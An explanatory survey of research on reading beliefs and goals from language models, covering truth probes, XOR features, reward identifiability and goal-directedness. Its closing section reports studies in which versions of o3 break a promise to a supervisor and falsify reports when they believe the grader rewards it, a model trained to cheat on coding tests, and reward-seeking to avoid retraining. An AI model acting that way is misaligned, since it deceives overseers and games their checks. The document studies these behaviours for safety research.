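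The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added rival features to the prompts. They tested CCS and two simpler methods that also need no labels, PCA and k-means. PCA splits the texts along the direction of greatest variance, and k-means sorts them into two clusters.

In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS, PCA and k-means did no better than chance at classifying film reviews with "Banana" and "Shed" added to them. PCA and k-means had mostly learned to tell the two words apart. Many of the CCS probes had too, some with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

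A more realistic prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative" at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even here the probe could have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the text, rather than detecting an opinion.

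In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She was always correct except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She never stated an opinion on the test question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

These prompts are artificial, and CCS classified the reviews well when nobody had added a rival feature. But its results also depended on ordinary wording choices. On questions that invite common misconceptions, telling the model to interpret each question literally raised accuracy in Chinchilla, though the effect was less consistent in other models. Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to decide which prompt reveals what the model knows.

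CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict, although PCA does not use consistency. This suggests that both find whichever feature is most prominent after the averages are subtracted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes CCS as relying on the assumption that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

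Farquhar and colleagues doubt that so few features behave like truth that researchers could find them all and pick out the model's own view. A model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Do language models store XORs?

Surprisingly, a linear probe can learn the added word. To score zero loss, the probe must give a high probability to "positive" after "Shed" and to "negative" after "Banana". This is an XOR of the added word and the final label, so the model's activations must already represent that XOR linearly. About half the texts with each label contain "Shed", so the XOR has the same average in both groups and subtracting the averages does not remove it.

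Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that language models often store XORs linearly. Marks thought this implausible and ran the experiments in the 2024 post on XORs to refute it, but afterwards accepted that Shah was right. Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on statements about which country a city is in, with and without "not". Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes could read the speaker, the presence of "not" and the truth of the statement. They could also read XORs of these features almost perfectly, including the XOR of the speaker and "not", which has no obvious use. This XOR remained readable after Marks subtracted the averages for statements with and without "not", as in CCS.

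If models stored every XOR as strongly as the features themselves, probes should hardly ever work on new kinds of data, but they can work if the XORs are weaker. Suppose the feature a shifts the activations by +3 or −3 along one direction, and a XOR b shifts them by +1 or −1 along a separate direction. A probe for a, trained only on examples with b = 0, gives the two directions weights of 3 and 1. When a is true, its output on those examples is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. When b = 1, the XOR changes sign and the output is 9 − 1 = 8, so the probe is still right. If both features had a strength of 3, the output would fall from 18 to 0, and the probe could do no better than chance.

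In LLaMA-2-13B, the XORs seem to have been weaker than the plain features. Whether a statement contained "not" and who was speaking showed up in the first and third directions of greatest variance, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but transfer from plain to negated statements was less reliable.

The discussion produced two kinds of explanation. The first is that XORs are a by-product of other computation. For instance, two features may share some attention heads, so that the model writes one slightly differently when the other is present. A probe could add up many such small differences. Marks found this type of explanation the most likely but thought it would take a surprising number of suitable features. After repeating the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, Marks rejected a simpler version,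 in which XORs appear by chance in any large network. One reader objected that a shuffled network is a poor comparison because it has no useful representations to combine.

The second explanation is that the model computes XORs because some are useful. Negation is a natural example, since "not" reverses the truth of a statement. Early layers might also compute many combinations before later layers can select the useful ones. Shah expected both explanations to be partly true, and expected XORs of three or more features to be too weak or not useful enough to appear.

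Another reader proved that a layer needs roughly 2^(n/2) activations for linear probes to read every XOR of n features. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations per layer, enough for at most 24 features, so it can store only a small share of the possible XORs. Results were weaker in smaller models. A probe can reach 75% accuracy by computing OR instead of XOR, and in Pythia-70M one reader got above that only in the last layer.

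The toy network in *Compressed Computation* supports the by-product explanation, because its task was to compute ANDs and the readable XORs were a side effect. Reading out a plain feature took weights of 4, −4, 2.7 and −2.7 on four groups of neurons, while reading out the XOR took 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3 on three of them. A penalty on squared weights would therefore be almost six times larger for the XOR. This difference fits Marks's finding that truth probes often transfer despite the XORs, but the toy network does not show that large language models produce XORs in the same way.

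### What wording alone can predict

Truth probes trained with labels avoid some of these problems because a random word cannot predict the labels, though the wording of the statements might. Garg measured how well the wording predicts the labels for probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, using the floor method applied earlier to Othello. The floor here is the accuracy of a classifier given only the words and short letter sequences in a statement.

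The floor was near 50% for most of the datasets, but it was 99% for statements that one number is larger than another and 97% for statements that one number is smaller. A statement that begins with "ninety-five is larger than" is probably true whatever comes next, so high accuracy within these two datasets is hardly evidence of anything inside the model.

Transfer to a different dataset is a better test because cues from one kind of statement seldom help with another. The table compares the floor with the probes for two sizes of Llama 2.

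| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect more than wording. The spelling of numbers doesn't help decide whether a Spanish word means "dog", and the wording classifier did no better than guessing.

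The last row shows how a rival property can be mistaken for truth. A "larger than" statement is true when its first number is larger, while a "smaller than" statement is then false. The 13B model's probe got 93% of the "smaller than" statements wrong, so it had probably learned something close to "the first number is larger". That property is the XOR of truth with the choice between "larger" and "smaller". Training on both kinds of statement rules it out, because that property then predicts only half the labels. The probes that transferred well were trained on both kinds of number comparison, or on both plain and negated statements about cities.

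### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what else a representation would need before it makes sense to call it a belief. Decision theorists usually infer beliefs from choices, for example by offering bets. This is hard with a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can inspect and change a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a representation inside the model that meets four standards, each to a greater or lesser degree:

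- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, handles combinations such as "A and B", and gives the same answer when the same content appears in other words.
- Uniformity: one method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

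The table applies the standards to the rivals above.

| Standard | A rival it excludes | A rival that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The added word, "Banana" or "Shed" | What most people would say |
| Coherence | A property that ignores the word "not" | What Alice thinks, if her opinions are consistent |
| Uniformity | "The first number is larger" | What most people would say |
| Use | Anything readable that the model ignores | What most people would say, if the model relies on it to predict text |

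High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe has found truth, because the test statements have to be clear and settled. On such statements, truth coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners", and it can also coincide with much cruder properties. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes by Azaria and Mitchell, whose data contained no negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences with "not", even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

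One can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true and easily verifiable" and truth in some other possible world among the properties that satisfy coherence. That seems right for settled facts, but "true and easily verifiable" should fail on questions like the one about stars. Neither "even" nor "odd" is easy to verify, so both would get a low probability, and the two would add up to less than 1. Truth in another world, or in a consistent story, would pass even this test.

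Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth separately for cities, numbers and people and still, in some sense, have beliefs. But a probe trained on cities would then reveal nothing about numbers or people, and researchers most need a probe where they have no labels to train one. Herrmann and Levinstein found weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's work, because the truth direction seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities. The good transfers in Garg's table suggest that the models also have a direction that works for both kinds of statement.

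To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can change it and see whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain. Marks and Tegmark ran a narrower test, editing the truth direction only while the model judged whether statements were true. A general test is difficult because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. More accurate beliefs would help both a model that tries to inform people and one that tries to deceive them, and different beliefs combined with different goals can lead to the same choice.

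The evidence supports the claim that the Llama 2 models' activations contain a variable that a linear probe can read and that separates true from false statements about familiar facts. The variable also carries over to new subjects and new wording. These tests do not distinguish a variable that tracks truth from one that tracks what most people would say. Testing common misconceptions could help, but if the probe classifies a popular myth as true, it may be reading popular opinion, or the model may itself have the fact wrong. As Farquhar and colleagues note, there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know. Calling the variable a belief would require evidence from such cases and evidence that the model relies on it in tasks that never mention truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may turn out to have nothing that meets their standards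 for belief.

### Decoded beliefs and actions

An agent that moves through an environment gives researchers more behaviour to compare with its supposed beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze described in text, where the agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and combined the results into a probability for each possible state. They also used the agent's moves to estimate how much it values each state.

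The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not making the best move under its decoded belief:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made)

Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is in state A and a 30% chance that it is in state B. From A, moving up leads to a state worth 1 and moving left leads to a state worth 0. From B, these values are reversed. The expected value is 0.7 for moving up and 0.3 for moving left, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.4.

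Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in text. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the right cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions fit its decoded beliefs better without making its beliefs about its surroundings more precise.

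The results could have other explanations. Spreading a belief over more states tends to shrink the gap by itself, because it brings the expected values of the moves closer together. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after the reasoning. The values fitted before the reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves on held-out data, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions, so they are a poor guide to what the agent preferred at that point.

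Direct questions gave simpler evidence of a gap between the model's reports and its moves. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. Its preferred move changed 682 times during the reasoning that Okcu and colleagues examined in detail, but only 14 of those changes came with a switch between right and wrong in any of its six reports about the current state.

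They also tried to control the agent's choice. Inserting a sentence endorsing its second-choice move into its reasoning nearly always changed its preference when it was undecided, and changed it 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure. Editing activations had much less effect. A direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases.

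Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information in those activations, since they tried only certain edits. The edits also targeted the choice of move, not the decoded beliefs. To test whether the agent relies on its decoded position, one would have to change that position and check whether the agent then moves as if it were in the new one.

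## Goals: reward functions and utilities that predict the same choices

To measure the belief-action gap, Okcu and colleagues needed to know how much an agent values each state, which they inferred from its moves. Even unlimited data on those moves would not fully determine these values, because many different goals lead to the same choices.

Reinforcement learning describes a goal as a reward function. R(s, a, s′) is the number an agent receives for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy specifies what to do in each state. An optimal policy maximises total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ.

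### Shaping a reward

Suppose an agent in state A can leave for a reward of 5 or go on to state B for no reward. In B it can finish for 10 or quit for 4. Every action except going on ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value V of a state is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can collect from there, so B has a value of 10. Q(s, a) is the highest it can collect from state s if it takes action a first. Going on from A has a Q of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 5 for leaving. The advantage of an action is Q − V, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

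Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward does not change which policies are optimal. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero for states that end the task. The table uses Φ(A) = 4 and Φ(B) = 8.

| Action | Reward | Q | Shaped reward | Shaped Q | Advantage in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
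| Leave from A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Go on from A | 0 | 9 | 3.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Finish from B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Quit from B | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | −6 |

The potential added on arriving in a state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ for the starting state remains. Every Q in A falls by 4 and every Q in B by 8, so the order of the actions in each state stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also keeps this order. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends part of this result, showing that shaping is still the only safe addition when one knows certain kinds of facts about the environment.

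If Φ equals V, the shaped rewards are −4, 0, 0 and −6, which are the advantages under the original rewards. Every state then has a value of zero under the shaped rewards.

### How much each kind of evidence fixes

Optimal choices are consistent with even more reward functions than those related by shaping. If leaving gave a reward of 8 instead of 5, an optimal agent would still go on. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function, provided it makes fewer mistakes when they would lose it more reward. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage). With β = 1, it leaves 1.8% of the time when the reward for leaving is 5 and 26.9% when it is 8.

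*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how far each kind of data determines the reward. If β is known, the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent determine the reward up to shaping and moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. β has to be known because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same choice probabilities. Shaping changes Q-values, so Q-values leave only the freedom to move reward between results.

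Reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can differ in another. Suppose an action tosses a fair coin. A reward of 10 for heads and nothing for tails averages 5, and so does a reward of 10 for tails and nothing for heads. If the coin is changed to land heads 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function can fit an agent's Q-values perfectly in one environment and still imply any average reward for an action whose results have changed.

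Changing the environment does not reveal shaping, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any transition dynamics. This holds only for rewards that can depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, the shaping term has to use the average of Φ(s′) over next states. That average changes with the environment, so no single reward of this kind is a shaped version of another in every environment.

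### One policy, many planners

So far we have assumed that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" to mean the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, including all of the agent's biases and errors. Suppose an observer knows that an agent always goes on from A and finishes from B. All five rows of the table fit this behaviour.

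| Planner | Rewards for leaving, going on | Rewards for finishing, quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 5, 0 | 10, 4 |
| Minimises total reward | −5, 0 | −10, −4 |
| Maximises the next reward only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Minimises the next reward only | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Ignores rewards and always does the same | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Any reward fits any policy when paired with the planner in the last row. Whatever an assistant did to serve this agent, some reward that fits the agent's behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

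Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair does not reliably identify the agent's goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Every pair has to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows add only a few instructions to a description of the policy, so they are close to the minimum, while a realistic account of a person's biases would be longer. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it needs only two extra minus signs, yet it attributes the opposite goal to the agent. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, which nobody has exactly defined. They conclude that one needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible planner or reward, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

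### Trading probability for utility

A planner can also contain false beliefs, so the same choices may reflect different combinations of beliefs and desires. Decision theory has an exact version of this trade-off. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, an agent has preferences between propositions such as "it rains and I have an umbrella". Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a utility U(A). If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

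As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains, preferences fix these utilities only up to a "fractional linear" transformation. The probabilities change along with them:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d)
U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

The constants must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the preferences in the same order.
- cU(A) + d > 0 for every proposition that could be true, which keeps probabilities positive.
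- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, which keeps the total probability at 1.

The transformation works because P and P × U are both additive over mutually exclusive propositions, and so is any weighted sum of the two. When c = 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the scale and zero point of utility change. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, the second condition forces c to be 0.

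The table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 for someone who has not yet decided whether to take an umbrella.

| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dry, umbrella | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Dry, no umbrella | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.46 |
| Umbrella | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| No umbrella | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.22 |

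Taking the umbrella is the best choice under both descriptions. The probability of rain is 50% in the first and only 37.5% in the second, but getting wet is twice as bad in the second.

Bolker's axioms require preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous. They also require "A or B" to rank between A and B, and every possible proposition to be divisible into narrower ones (the four cases in the table could be split by temperature, for instance). The last axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. If someone is indifferent between two propositions, the two are equally probable exactly when the person is still indifferent after each is joined by "or" to a third proposition that the person ranks differently. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition is used. The transformation does not change the result, because it multiplies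 the probabilities of propositions with equal utility by the same number.

An extra assumption can single out one description. In the first description, rain is equally likely with or without the umbrella, while in the second its probability is 45% with the umbrella and 28% without. If we assume that the person considers the weather independent of the choice, c must be 0 in this example, and the probability of rain is 50%. Other theories, such as Leonard Savage's, derive probabilities from a person's preferences among gambles that attach any outcome to any event. Broome points out that many of these gambles are causally impossible, because no coin toss can decide tomorrow's weather.

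### What looking inside adds

Two agents can make the same choices while storing different numbers. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for agents that learn by updating a table of Q-values. One learner receives shaping rewards and starts from zero, while the other receives only the ordinary rewards but starts its table at Φ(s). Suppose both go on from state A to state B, and each update moves a Q-value halfway to its new estimate. The value for going on rises from 0 to 1.6 in the first learner and from 4 to 5.6 in the second. The two entries still differ by Φ(A) = 4, and this gap never changes if the learners have the same experiences. Learners that choose by comparing Q-values within a state, as most do, therefore behave identically.

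Anyone who can read the tables can tell these learners apart. This is harder in a neural network, because activations have no labels. If a linear probe can read both V and Φ from a layer, it can also read V − Φ, so its accuracy would support either description. The output doesn't distinguish them either, because adding the same number to the logits of all actions in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network can therefore choose well with correct advantages alone, without storing a reward or the value of any state.

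Interchange interventions could do better. Suppose two networks choose by adding the next reward to the discounted value of the next state, one using the original rewards and the other the shaped ones. A third state, C, has the same value as B under the original rewards, 10, but a potential of 15. While each network is deciding in A, we replace the stored value of B with the stored value of C. In the first network, this replaces 10 with 10, so the network still goes on. In the second, it replaces 2 with −5. Going on is now worth 3.2 − 4.5 = −1.3, less than the 1 for leaving, so the network leaves.

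The same kind of test could rule out the planner that ignores rewards, since changing a stored reward would have no effect on that planner. But no experiment could show whether a network maximises a stored number or minimises its negative, because the sign is only a label. The test also needs a limit on the alignment map, since a flexible enough map can make any of these algorithms appear to fit.

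### A search through the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, looked for goals in the weights of networks. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points with a straight boundary. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but neither kind did better than chance. They inferred that "goals are not directly encoded", though they accept that the bias of their classifiers could be responsible.

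The inference does not follow. A network's weights determine its output for every input. If networks trained on the two tasks respond differently to even one input, their weights must contain the difference, and the classifiers failed to extract it. If they never respond differently, the same boundary solves both tasks, and there is no difference in behavior for a goal to explain.

A tiny linear network shows how a classifier could fail. The network multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. It outputs x when the weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and −x when they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These are the four corners of the XOR square, so no linear classifier can separate the two tasks from the raw weights, although the sign of w₁w₂ distinguishes them. Larger networks with hidden layers have many more such symmetries, in which different weights compute the same function, and Rajcic and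 Søgaard do not describe correcting for them. A nonlinear classifier could in principle learn to do so, but 1,000 examples may be too few. The experiment also used no activations and no agents that act over time, so it provides little evidence about whether one could find a goal in an agent's activations.

Their conceptual argument is stronger. They imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. In a maze where only the cheese is yellow, "seeks cheese" and "seeks yellow things" predict the same moves. Goals can also differ in endless finer ways, such as whether any cheese will do. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. However, for any two of these goals, one can build a maze where they predict different moves, for example by adding a yellow block. It is still impossible to rule out every finer distinction at once.

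### A goal square in the activations

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, the model in Okcu and colleagues' maze, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked goal square. They used probes on the model's activations to classify each cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe classified 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear one 39.1%. The nonlinear probe found the goal in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often marked neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal. Accuracy was 75% before the model reasoned in text and 60% afterward.

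A probe also decoded plans, predicting the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too low because an agent crossing an open grid often repeats the same move.

The decoded map accounts for some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong move would also have been right on the decoded grid. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded grid did at every size, though only barely on the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the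 agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions raised the decoded grid's score above the real grid's, but it also gave more moves a chance to count as right.

None of this shows that the model's goal is to reach the square. The prompt contains the square's position, and a model told to avoid the square would also need that position. The plans are closer to a goal, but a probe for upcoming moves predicts behaviour, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Replacing activations in one layer at the positions the map probes had read did not change the agent's move. Only edits to all layers at once, at other positions in the text, had an effect.

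Some of the best evidence about the agent's goals came from changing the grid. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The goal "reach the goal square" does not predict these choices. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

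### Making two goals disagree

The same approach can distinguish two goals that matter for safety. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a language model's outputs. One model might do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish them by changing what the model believes about the grader.

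They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour f and another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents never describe how a model behaves. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy shows f than the second does.

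Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not be enough, because a model that starts writing code in the grader's favourite style may assume that users like the style too. In early trials, models that the researchers had trained to please one authority read documents about another authority's preferences and inferred that the first shared them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't complete its coding task without it. The table, from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, shows how often the model broke this promise.

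| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. In 14 tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap between the grader and other authorities also grew during training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less. The trend was clear in some tests and mixed in others.

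The researchers also tried the method on models whose goals they thought they knew. They had trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another version to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap for one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

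These results are hard to explain if the late version of o3 just does what its developers want. But that inference assumes the documents changed only the model's beliefs. On the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, so they had some effect unrelated to who wanted what. Comparing two copies of the model removes such an effect only if it is equally strong in both.

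The size of the gap also depends on both belief and desire, so a model that firmly believes the documents and cares a little about the grader could have the same gap as one that half believes them and cares a lot. A growing gap might therefore mean that later versions absorb the documents better. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend. The gaps between other authorities changed little, which supports their finding, since better absorption should have widened those gaps too. But their evidence for the trend comes from a single training run.

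### Claims that hold under every description

The table shows which claims about an agent stay the same when one replaces a description with an equivalent one.

| Claim | Shaping the reward | Changing planner and reward together | Changing probability and utility together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the agent chooses | Same | Same | Same |
| How much better that option is than another | Same | Can reverse | Can change |
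| How good a single state or event is | Can change | Can reverse | Can change |
| How likely an event is | Same | Can change | Can change |

Choices alone can test only the first row. The other rows become testable with an added assumption, such as that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, or that it considers the weather independent of its umbrella. The target of a probe trained to read "the value of this state" is therefore well defined only under such an assumption. Similarly, a truth probe needs statements on which truth and popular opinion differ.

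Claims about what a model will choose in new conditions are also testable, and many useful claims about goals can take this form. "The model values honesty" could mean several things, but "the model keeps its promise even when it believes the grader rewards breaking it" can be tested, and it was usually false for the late version of o3.

A grader gap is consistent with more than one goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it only to avoid being retrained, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. One could distinguish the first two motives by training a model on documents in which the grader still scores its outputs but nobody uses the scores to retrain it. A model that values approval for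 its own sake should keep following the grader, while one that only wants to avoid retraining should stop.
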